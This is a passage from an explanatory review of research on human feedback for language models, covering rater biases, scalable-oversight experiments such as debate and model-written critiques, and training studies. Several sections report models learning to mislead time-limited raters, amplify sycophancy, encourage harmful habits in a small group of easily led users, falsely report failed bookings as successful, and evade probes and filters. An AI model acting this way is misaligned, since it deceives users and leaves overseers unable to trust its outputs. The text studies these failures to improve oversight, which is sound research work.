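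The two studies agree on refusals. Findeis and colleagues' result looks much weaker than the 31-point drop that Movva and colleagues report because strength depends on how often a trait occurs as well as how much it matters. Multiplying −0.31 by the 16% of pairs with a refusal gives −0.05, in line with Findeis and colleagues' result. For formatting, the same calculation gives 0.09, about half the 0.17 that Findeis and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Movva and colleagues controlled for length, and well-formatted answers tend to be longer. The two studies also defined formatting differently and used different samples of conversations.

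### Taking style out of a ranking

Arena ranks chatbots by fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to visitors' votes, which gives each chatbot one score. If voters reward formatting, a chatbot can climb the ranking by using more of it. Arena's team published a correction for formatting and other aspects of style in August 2024, and another for sentiment in April 2025.

A correction of this kind adds the difference in style to the regression:

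ln(odds that X beats Y) = score of X − score of Y + γ × (style of X − style of Y)

where γ is the weight that voters give to style, estimated from the votes along with the models' scores. For a simple example, let style be 1 for an answer with headings and lists and 0 for one without, and suppose two models meet 1,000 times:

| Answers | Votes | X wins |
|---|---|---|
| X formatted, Y plain | 800 | 480 (60%) |
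| Both in the same style | 200 | 90 (45%) |
| All | 1,000 | 570 (57%) |

Without the correction, X's score is higher than Y's by ln(0.57 / 0.43), or 0.28, because X won 57% of all the votes. When both answers have the same style, the style term is zero. X won 45% of those votes, so the corrected difference between X's score and Y's is ln(0.45 / 0.55), or −0.20. X won 60% of the other 800 votes, so the corrected difference plus γ must equal ln(0.60 / 0.40), or 0.41, which makes γ 0.61. X was ahead only because it formatted more of its answers, and Y ranks higher after the correction.

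But if headings and lists made instructions easier to follow, the correction discounts something useful that X did. The formula also gives formatting the same value on every question, although a numbered list may improve a recipe but spoil a condolence letter.

Movva and colleagues corrected the ranking differently, by reversing votes against refusals. This moved 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on Arena's scale, where a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of the time. The researchers judged that developers should not follow the voters' preference here, but did not treat it as a mistake about quality.

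### Raters who want different things

A single weight for a feature, calculated from all raters' choices, can hide disagreement among them. In the Community Alignment dataset, replacing bullet points with paragraphs lowered an answer's win rate by 48 points. But when Movva and colleagues let the weight vary by rater, they estimated that 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. No other feature in the dataset divided raters as much. They note that Zhang and colleagues' *Diverging Preferences* (2024) also found that raters disagreed about response style in other datasets.

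A single score for each answer can't suit both groups, so Movva and colleagues adjusted just this weight for each rater, using up to 16 of the rater's conversations. This improved predictions of the rater's other choices by only about one percentage point, on a measure where guessing scores 50%.

Preferences also differ between datasets. Flippant jokes made answers more likely to win on Reddit and Arena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF. Arena voters liked an informal tone, which PRISM's raters disliked more than any other feature the researchers compared. Developers often train on a mixture of datasets, so these preferences may cancel out or affect the model in unexpected ways. The prompts also differ between datasets, so these differences don't necessarily mean that the raters have different tastes. PRISM's organisers encouraged people to discuss contentious subjects such as abortion and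 religion, where people are more likely to dislike a joke.

Two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each of the 10,000 pairs in the MultiPref dataset, so their preferences can be compared directly. Findeis and colleagues found that all three groups favoured longer answers, with a strength of 0.30 to 0.32 for experts, 0.37 for non-experts and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. They suggest that non-experts and LLM judges may follow simpler rules of thumb. Experts may also have made more random errors, which would lower the measured strength of every trait, so these figures alone do not show that experts judged better.

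### When a preferred feature only accompanies quality

In a regression, a feature may predict raters' choices without being the reason for them. If raters care only about accuracy and always recognise it, and the longer answer is more accurate in 60% of pairs, they will choose the longer answer 60% of the time.

Adding accuracy to the regression would solve this if researchers could measure it perfectly, but usually a language model labels it and makes mistakes. Suppose the labels are right 75% of the time, whichever answer is longer. Raters choose the answer labelled as more accurate 82% of the time when it is also the longer one, and 67% of the time when it is the shorter one. Length still seems to matter, and in this example its weight is 0.41 with or without the accuracy labels.

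When Sharma and colleagues report the effect of a feature with all else equal, "equal" is based on GPT-4's labels. They checked the labels by hand and got similar results with Claude 2, but both models may miss the same errors. Movva and colleagues say that their features correlate with raters' choices but may not cause them, and Findeis and colleagues say the same about the traits they describe as "encouraged".

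The sustainability weight in Community Alignment apparently reflects raters rejecting irrelevant answers rather than a dislike of environmental advice. Movva and colleagues read the pairs and found that the prompts had nothing to do with sustainability. A dislike of environmental advice would also be surprising, since 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on these choices could still learn to mark down sustainability in general, including on prompts where it matters.

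Another approach is to compare only answers that are equally correct. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues that did this and found what they call typicality bias. Raters tended to favour answers to which a base model assigned higher probability, which usually have more conventional wording or ideas. Even a reward model that predicted raters perfectly would therefore push a model towards conventional answers. Because the answers were matched on correctness, the typical ones can't have won by being right more often. They may still have been clearer, which would be a good reason to choose them.

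Researchers can better identify what causes a preference by changing one feature of an answer and leaving the rest alone, as in the randomised experiments on wording. This is easy with a reward model, which can score any number of edited answers. For example, a researcher might add two sentences that only repeat what the answer has already said. If the score rises from 1.2 to 1.7, the Bradley–Terry formula implies that raters would choose the padded version 62% of the time. Since the padding adds no information, the reward model must be rewarding length or something else that came with the extra sentences.

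Such an edit shows what the reward model responds to, but not whether it learned this from raters or got it wrong. To find out, the researcher has to show people the same two versions. If only 40% choose the padded one, the reward model overestimates how much people like length, and better training data might correct it. If 62% choose it, the reward model is predicting their choices accurately, and the developer has to decide whether to train on that preference. The edit also has to change only what the researcher intended, which is harder for tone than for padding because rewriting an answer to sound less certain can easily change what it claims.

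## Oversight experiments: whether raters notice errors they cannot easily check

Preference data usually don't record whether the answer a rater chose was right. To find out whether raters notice errors, researchers pick questions that have definite answers known to the researchers, in fields the raters know little about, such as law or medicine. A language model answers, sometimes wrongly, and the raters decide what to believe.

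Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods meant to help people supervise a model on work they can't check themselves. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed testing such methods by "sandwiching", which means choosing a task on which the model does better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants, who stand in for those supervisors, try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help. Experts mark the results only at the end.

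Participants' accuracy should be compared with the model's own, because a participant can always copy the model's answer. If the model is right 75% of the time, so is someone who copies every answer without judging any of them. A method that raises people's accuracy from 55% to 71% has helped them, but they would have done better by copying every answer.

### Chatting with an unreliable model

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) tried a very simple method: they let people chat however they liked with an Anthropic chatbot with 52 billion parameters. One group answered multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU, which range from school to professional subjects. Another answered questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, too little time to read the story.

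| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, with the best prompting method tried | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts or untimed readers (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than either people or the model alone. They devised their own ways of testing it. Some asked about each option as a separate true-or-false question, restarting the chat each time so that the model could not repeat its earlier answers. Those who had a story to search asked the model for a quotation and then looked for it in the text.

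These results come from only four people per task. The team hired five per task but excluded one from each group who, working alone, did far better than the others and also beat the model. This was reasonable because sandwiching requires participants who lack some of the model's knowledge, but Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that it also makes it harder to see cases where the model doesn't help. They also revealed the right answer after each question, so participants could learn which strategies worked. A real supervisor wouldn't have that advantage, although accuracy rose by less than one percentage point on average between the first and second halves of the work.

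Using the model also raised people's confidence. On the exam questions, their confidence rose from 54%, slightly below their accuracy without the model, to 80%, slightly above their accuracy with it. Participants sometimes accepted confident, plausible claims that were false.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and proposed a less encouraging explanation. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. For example, someone might know 43% of the exam answers and guess among four options on the others. Alone, that person gets 57% right (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25). If they copy the model on the questions they don't know, and it is right on 57% of them, they get 75% (0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57). These are the scores that Bowman and colleagues reported, and the person in this example gets them without evaluating anything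 the model wrote. The calculation probably overestimates the score from copying slightly, because the questions people don't know may also be harder for the model.

The evidence for this explanation is the length of the chats. On exam questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong. In a second dataset from the same team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If questioning the model exposed its mistakes, one might expect longer chats to go with right answers. But people ask more about questions they find hard, so longer chats could go with wrong answers even if the questioning helped.

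On the story questions, Recchia and colleagues found no link between chat length and accuracy. The same calculation predicts a score of 72% on these questions, but participants scored 77%. Participants could check an answer by looking up a quotation, which may explain the difference.

### When the model usually knows more

Someone who knows some answers that the model doesn't can do well with this strategy, but the advantage shrinks as models learn more. Recchia and colleagues therefore tested 192 people on subjects they knew little about. Each person answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the model was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

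The model was most likely GPT-3.5. The paper's introduction to the experiment names GPT-4, but its description of the method and its appendix both name GPT-3.5.

Participants gave a probability for each answer, chatted with the model for as long as they liked, then gave new probabilities. They knew the model was usually but not always right, and their instructions included the tips from Bowman and colleagues' participants. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, below the 75% they would have got by copying the model's answers. The probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81.

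Participants moved further towards the model's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. The average shift would have taken someone from 50% to 82% on a right answer and to 69% on a wrong one. So they had some sense of when the model was wrong, but on average they still moved towards its mistakes.

The paper reports that participants ended up right in 72 cases where the model had been wrong. Together with the overall accuracy of 71%, this gives approximate figures for the rest:

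| | Participant ended up right | Participant did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (576 cases) | 473 | 103 |
| Model wrong (192 cases) | 72 | 120 |

Participants therefore corrected 72 of the model's mistakes but lost about 103 of its right answers. They accepted about 63% of wrong answers (their false positive rate).

Participants contributed little to 20 of the 72 corrections, because the model gave the right answer during the chat after getting it wrong when the researchers asked beforehand. In 40 corrections, about a fifth of all the model's mistakes, participants caught the model contradicting itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would not work on a model whose mistaken beliefs are consistent, or on one that deceives competently.

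Copying the AI's answers, however, gives a developer no training signal, because a rater who accepts every answer doesn't show which ones are wrong. Participants in this experiment gave a weak signal, rejecting about 38% of the wrong answers and 18% of the right ones. If a developer had kept only the answers they accepted, about 80% would have been right, compared with 75% of all the answers.

### Arguments for both answers

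Before chatting, half the participants read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. Recchia and colleagues hoped this would reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. Earlier psychological research had found that making people consider the opposite view reduces this bias.

The arguments made people more cautious about the model's answer. Final accuracy was 73% with them and 69% without, but there was no reliable overall benefit. When the model was wrong, participants who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. The researchers had not planned that comparison, so another experiment needs to confirm the result.

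The same participants, who had read both arguments, had a worse average Brier score (0.376) than those who had not (0.329). The Brier score measures how close someone's probabilities come to the truth. It is the average squared difference between each probability and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong), so lower is better.

When a model answers three questions out of four correctly, doubting it improves a rater's score on the question it gets wrong but worsens it on the other three. Someone who gives every answer a 75% probability of being correct gets a Brier score of 0.19 (lower is better), and someone who gives every answer 60% gets 0.21. Recchia and colleagues therefore caution that the difference may not recur where the model is right less often.

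### Research after seeing the model's answer

The participants had spent a median of about seven minutes on each question and had no outside sources. For a second experiment, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave a second probability. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, before giving a final probability. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions. One group also received a list from GPT-4 of things to look up.

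| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Copying GPT-4 | 75% |
| Its answer and online research | 74% |
| Its answer, online research and suggestions | 73% |
| Online research only (10 people) | 73% |

After twenty minutes of research, people were no more accurate than if they had copied the answer at the start. Suggested questions didn't help, and in the first of two waves of participants they were associated with slightly worse results. Experts judged only about 40% of these questions likely to lead a non-expert to something useful.

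Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after researching it, even when the answer was wrong. This was also true in the second wave, where they earned a $15 bonus for each right answer, so a lack of motivation probably doesn't explain it. Recchia and colleagues think participants may have grown more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims. In their Lojban example, GPT-4's reasoning was a series of small claims about what each part of the sentence meant, and someone could confirm most of these but miss the one that mattered.

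Participants may have initially believed the model's answer because of automation bias, the tendency to assume that a machine is right and to neglect evidence against it. Confirmation bias may then have led them to favour evidence for that answer during their research. But the questions GPT-4 got wrong may also mislead people who search the web without seeing its answer, because the easiest pages to find may support the wrong answer. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to compare the accuracy of people who had seen GPT-4's answers to those questions with that of people who hadn't.

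The ten people who never saw GPT-4's answer are too few for that comparison, but their scores varied widely. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 who had seen it, and two scored only 50% and 58%. The scores of people who had seen the answer were much closer together, as one would expect if most of them usually ended up agreeing with GPT-4. A developer with able and persistent researchers might therefore learn more by asking them to work out their own answer first. An earlier study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, which Bowman and colleagues cite, found that people working with an AI system did worse when they saw its answer before trying the problem themselves.

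### Critiques written by a model

A critique points the rater to a specific passage and explains what may be wrong with it, whereas a list of topics to research leaves the rater to find the error. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues trained language models to write such critiques. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), their results were mixed for oversight because larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but were also better critics.

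In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and to describe each one. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and the team trained CriticGPT on those ratings using RLHF. The contractors were better judges because they knew where the bug was and could see whether a critique had found it.

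CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than contractors did when they reviewed the code themselves. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors missed more bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and also because some didn't know particular software libraries. Contractors were asked to insert bugs that an existing AI critic missed at least once in three attempts, so the bugs were not chosen to suit a model.

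CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist, much more often than people did. When contractors started from its critique and edited it, they often deleted comments and less often added them. The edited critiques were more complete than those people wrote alone. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, they were no more complete but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. So the people mainly removed false alarms, while the model found most of the errors.

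A further test used answers from ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. CriticGPT criticised a large sample of these answers, and contractors reviewed the ones where it reported a problem. In 24% of these reviews, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When other contractors rechecked "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time.

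This suggests that raters miss many faults that they would recognise if someone pointed them out. But the gap may overstate how much the critiques help, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. If it reported problems in half of all answers, for example, the rate across all answers would be at least 12%. There was no answer key, so some reviewers may have accepted an invented fault. Inserted bugs avoid that difficulty, but they differ from the mistakes models make naturally.

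McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would improve training, but they did not test this by training a new coding model on the assisted ratings. They also warned that critics could introduce consistent biases. If a critic regularly misses one kind of error, raters who rely on it will probably miss those errors too.

### Debate

In a debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, assuming that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. A rater who couldn't find the flaw in an argument might recognise it once the other side had explained it.

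Experiments on whether debate helps people judge answers have had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews them before reporting a new one. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not help people answer hard reading comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate did help when the debaters could read a text that was hidden from the judge. Khan and colleagues (2024) used the same arrangement with language models as debaters, and judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

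Hiding the text from the judge gives the debaters useful information to share. Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when language-model judges had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently beat letting the judges answer directly. Carro and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues in which debate helped only if the debaters were better than the judge at identifying the right answer.

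The results also depend on what researchers compare debate with. Many use consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer researchers assign it. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so a judge who always trusts the model is right only half the time. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which made the judges less accurate. Debate can therefore beat consultancy simply by giving people a reason not to trust a model told to argue for a wrong answer.

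In open consultancy, the model argues for the answer it thinks is right. Suppose a judge agrees with the model 90% of the time, whether or not it is right. If the model is instead assigned the right answer half the time, the judge will be right 50% of the time. If the model chooses its own answers and is right on 75% of questions, the judge will be right 70% of the time. Open consultancy is therefore a harder baseline for debate to beat, and it is closer to ordinary use. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which an oversight method had helped human judges do better than they would with open consultancy, using a leading model.

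Kenton and colleagues compared the two using language models as judges. Debate had no consistent advantage overall, but it did better when the model being checked was wrong. Recchia and colleagues found the same pattern with people who read arguments for both answers.

### A debate experiment with a recent model

Carro and colleagues tested 507 people, with Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant. The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One asked whether US policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only encouraged exploratory research. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

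The study was designed to include roughly equal numbers of people who began with a true belief about the general topic and people who began with a false one. In 2025, Rahman and colleagues had also studied the effect of earlier beliefs on debate. In the new experiment, each person saw only one debate, so that what they learned from one could not affect how they judged another.

| | Before | After |
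|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Debate, in groups that later discussed it | 52% | 63% |
| Consultancy | 51% | 49% |

Only the gain in the first row was statistically significant. In that row, 38 of 92 people answered correctly at first, and 53 did afterwards. But if all 92 had guessed, 53 or more would have been right about 9% of the time, and part of the rise may be a return towards 50% from an unusually low start. The group in the second row began near 50% and still improved, which a return towards 50% would not explain. Together, the two results make it likely that debate helped, though the benefit was modest.

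Combining people's votes after they had read the debate, with more weight on confident votes, raised accuracy to 65%. Letting them discuss the debate before voting did not raise accuracy further. Of the judgements people made after reading a debate, either alone or before a group discussion, 61% were right. Among those made with at least 85% confidence, 75% were right, but these were only about a quarter of the total, so a developer who used only confident judgements would have to discard the other three quarters.

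This experiment did not test how participants would do if they simply accepted Claude's own answer, because the researchers assigned Claude its side in both debate and consultancy. The researchers also used five commercial models as judges, all of which they considered less capable than Claude Opus 4.5. These models chose the right statement 84% to 93% of the time before reading any debate. A participant who copied the answers of any one of them would have done far better than the people who read debates, which suggests that deferring to Claude would have worked better too.

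Debate still has a use. Copying works when the model is trying to give the right answer, but debate is meant for cases where the supervisor can't assume this. In the consultancy experiments, where the model argued for a wrong answer half the time, people did no better than guessing. Debate at least lets them hear the other side. But it may be a poor fit for some of the work developers most want to check. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing methods, including debate, have no good way to combine many pieces of evidence that share the same assumptions.

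### Help that raters ignore and help they trust too much

How a model presents its help also affects whether people use it well. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a study from Google DeepMind, raters checked facts with different kinds of help from an AI assistant. Those who saw its verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than unassisted raters when the assistant was wrong. Telling them how confident the assistant was didn't prevent this.

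Showing raters only search results, or a debate, did no measurable harm when the assistant was wrong, but it didn't measurably help when the assistant was right either. The researchers suggest that raters may have ignored the search results and debates. A developer therefore can't judge an assistant only by whether it misleads people, because it won't mislead people who ignore it.

A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Recchia and colleagues, covered 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It usually beat both when people were better than the system, but usually did worse than the system when the system was better. The two chat experiments are consistent with this pattern. Bowman and colleagues' participants were about as good as the model on exam questions and gained from using it.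 In Recchia and colleagues' experiment, the model was 20 points ahead, and people lost some of that lead by overruling it.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes another option, which is to combine separate judgements from people and automatic raters instead of having people revise the machine's answer. For example, people could judge only the cases where the automatic rater is unsure. Suppose the automatic rater is confident about 80% of answers and right on 95% of those, but right on only 55% of the rest. Alone, it is right 87% of the time. If people judge the uncertain 20% and are right 70% of the time, the total rises to 90%. But people would never see the 4% of all answers on which the automatic rater is confident and wrong.

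## Training experiments: what models learn from imperfect approval

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Sixty are right and convincing, 30 are wrong and unconvincing, and 10 are wrong but convincing. Raters approve whatever convinces them, so they accept all the right answers and catch 30 of the 40 errors. The developer then trains the model to give only the kinds of answer that raters approved. If those kinds keep their proportions, accuracy rises from 60% to 86% (60 in 70). But all the remaining errors are convincing, so the same raters, working just as carefully, catch none of them, and their false positive rate rises from 25% to 100%.

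In this example, the model could replace its unconvincing errors with right answers. On questions that are too hard for it, it may only be able to replace them with convincing errors. If it did that with all 30 unconvincing errors, approval would rise from 70% to 100% while accuracy stayed at 60%. To find out what happens in practice, researchers have to train a model on approval and compare raters' verdicts with known right answers before and after training.

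### An experiment with real raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three rewards. The true reward is what the developer wants, in this case a correct answer. The human reward is the verdict of a person with limited time. The proxy reward is the automatic score that training raises. The experiment measured how training on the proxy reward changed the other two.

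In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained the model in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. One was fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments, made without a time limit, and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena.

In the programming task, a model wrote Python programs. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem (34 on average). The team had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so it simulated one. Raters in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, so the simulated reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem and 0 otherwise.

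Real people judged the results in both tasks. Thirty-five experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes per question and could see the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after training. The team had dropped applicants who did badly in practice rounds or simply agreed with the model.

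| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading: Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three runs. In programming, approval and raters' errors both rose by about 14 points, so nearly all the extra approval went to wrong programs. In the first reading run, raters ended up less accurate than chance. The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong doesn't explain their rise.

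Carelessness doesn't explain the results either. Readers used their full three minutes both times, and the students spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests. Most raters, between 71% and 90% depending on the run, made more errors after the model was trained, so the change wasn't caused by a few gullible people.

Raters' comments suggest that the wrong answers had become harder to fault. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were more coherent and cited evidence that looked more relevant, though some of it was invented. The wrong programs were harder to read and passed the simple checks students tended to make.

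As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true reward. These models gave more right answers, which shows that the training procedure could improve performance on the tasks. They also misled raters much less often when they were wrong. So the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, seems to have caused the problem. But approval of the control models rose only slightly or fell, partly because the training had not taught the reading model to explain its answers well. A developer who compared the models by approval alone would have chosen the misleading ones.

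### How far the result reaches

Both models were small, with about 7 billion parameters. The experiment can't show whether a more capable model would have found more right answers, as in the opening example, or become better at defending wrong ones.

The time limits matter most for the reading task. Passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words, which takes around 15 minutes to read at an ordinary pace. Raters had three minutes, so they had to rely on the model's argument and whatever they could find by skimming. They were wrong more than 40% of the time even before the model's training. The result therefore applies to hurried judgements. Wen and colleagues point out that much of the feedback companies collect is also hurried, and comes from untrained users who may spend about a minute on it.

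In programming, the two-test reward matched raters' verdicts about as closely as raters matched each other (a correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.63). But the reward trained the model to pass simple tests, and the students mostly used simple tests, so its programs were likely to pass them. The result is still informative because wrong programs passed tests that the students wrote themselves and that played no part in training. The reading results are stronger evidence about human approval, because both reward models learned from real people's judgements.

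Wen and colleagues also tested whether developers could detect misleading answers by looking inside the model. They used a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether its output is wrong. The probe did little better than guessing on the models trained with RLHF, although similar probes had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

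### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

Wen and colleagues' raters made many mistakes from the start, but a slight bias can also have a large effect. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes a model endorse users' false beliefs more often. With the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, the ideal result of training is that

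new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(k × r)

where r is the answer's score and k is the strength of optimisation, which is greater when the penalty is weaker. The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to".

Suppose raters prefer an answer that endorses the user's mistake to one that corrects it 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the endorsement then scores ln(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41, higher. Each extra unit of k multiplies the odds of an endorsement by 1.5. For a model that endorsed 20% of mistakes before training, the results are:

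| Strength of optimisation (k) | Mistakes endorsed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 5 | 65% |
| 10 | 94% |

Training can push a model's behaviour past the raters' 60–40 split, because it makes higher-scoring responses more likely instead of reproducing the proportions of raters' choices. If raters had preferred the correction 60% of the time, the same training at k = 10 would have cut endorsements to less than 1%.

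Real answers vary more than this. Shapira and colleagues show that, when optimisation is weak, whether the model becomes more or less sycophantic depends on the sign of the average log-odds of raters choosing an endorsement over a correction. Raters may therefore prefer the endorsement in most pairs without making the model more sycophantic. If they choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth, the log-odds for the nine add up to 9 × 0.405, or about 3.6, and the log-odds for the tenth are −4.6. The average is negative, so weak optimisation makes endorsements less common.

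Strong optimisation favours the highest-scoring answers, so a few very persuasive endorsements of a user's mistaken view can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average. This may help explain why Sharma and colleagues found so many sycophantic replies when they used a reward model to pick from 4,096 attempts.

Shapira and colleagues tested part of this with publicly available reward models and no new raters. They used prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the user's view and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a reward model pick the best of several ordinary answers. As the number of answers grew, the model picked endorsements more often on the prompts where they had scored higher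 and less often on the rest, as the theory predicts.

This supports the claim about what optimisation does to a biased score. It doesn't show that raters' bias caused the bias in the score, because nobody measured the preferences of the raters behind those reward models. The argument that it did relies on a proof that assumes unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can assign any score. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a different source of rater bias.

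The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues prove that the right penalty returns endorsements to their original rate while changing the trained model as little as possible. In the 60–40 example, a penalty of 0.41 cancels the advantage. They did not train a model this way. To apply the penalty, a developer would need a program that recognises endorsements, including implied ones, and the model could learn to exploit that program's mistakes.

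They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because a user who holds a false belief may prefer an answer that matches it.

### Feedback from users

Users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cost a company almost nothing to collect. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings of this kind from users simulated by other language models. Their main model was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. In some conversations, users wanted support for a harmful habit and rated the chatbot well for giving it. In others, they asked for a booking and couldn't see that the booking system had failed.

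The chatbot behaved almost entirely safely at first, but after a few rounds of training it was encouraging harmful habits and telling users that failed bookings had gone through. The simulated users rewarded this behaviour, so the result is not very surprising, though the original model's safety training might have prevented it.

In a more revealing version of the experiment, only some users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when they made up just 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. To see why such a small group can matter, suppose harmful encouragement earns +1 from 2% of users and −1 from the other 98%. If the chatbot must treat everyone alike, encouragement earns −0.96 on average and training removes it. But if the conversation shows which kind of user is talking, the chatbot can encourage only the 2%, earning their reward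 without the penalty from the rest. In the experiment, users' descriptions implied which users were easily led, but Williams and colleagues report that the exact cue did not matter.

Such behaviour is hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed no change in the model that targeted 2% of users. A test without the cues won't trigger the behaviour, and even a random sample of 1,000 real conversations would include only about 20 with the affected group.

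Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75% of the training mixture, did little to prevent the harmful behaviour, although it improved scores on the standard tests. Using a language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking task, this filter stopped the chatbot's false claims of success, but the chatbot then started discouraging users from booking at all, which the filter was worse at detecting.

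Williams and colleagues did not use real users because of cost and ethics, and they call one of their four settings unrealistic. Their results show how training on exploitable feedback affects models, but not how much of that feedback real users give. They also note that hired raters are safer than users in one way. A model normally knows nothing about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can only learn tactics that work on raters in general.

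### Judging after the consequences

Someone who rates advice at the end of a conversation doesn't yet know how it will turn out. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether delaying the rating would help. Their chatbots advised online shoppers who had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could not see the products' features. One chatbot learned from ratings that shoppers gave straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings they gave after finding out whether their purchase met the requirement. A language model played the shoppers for both chatbots during training.

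An immediate rating depends on what the customer expects, so the chatbot can raise the rating by raising those expectations. In the second method, called hindsight simulation, a model simulates the outcome of the purchase without using the chatbot's claims about the product. Overstating the product's qualities no longer raises the rating once the customer learns the truth. An inaccurate simulation can still remove the incentive to mislead, provided the chatbot's words don't influence the simulation's errors.

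To test the trained chatbots, the team recruited 200 real people and assigned half to each chatbot. It scored their decisions on a scale it called true utility. Buying the cheapest suitable product scored 1, buying a more expensive suitable one scored less, buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
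| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People using the chatbot trained on immediate ratings would have done better on average if they had bought nothing. But before they learned the outcome, people were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, so a developer who measured satisfaction only then would have missed the difference.

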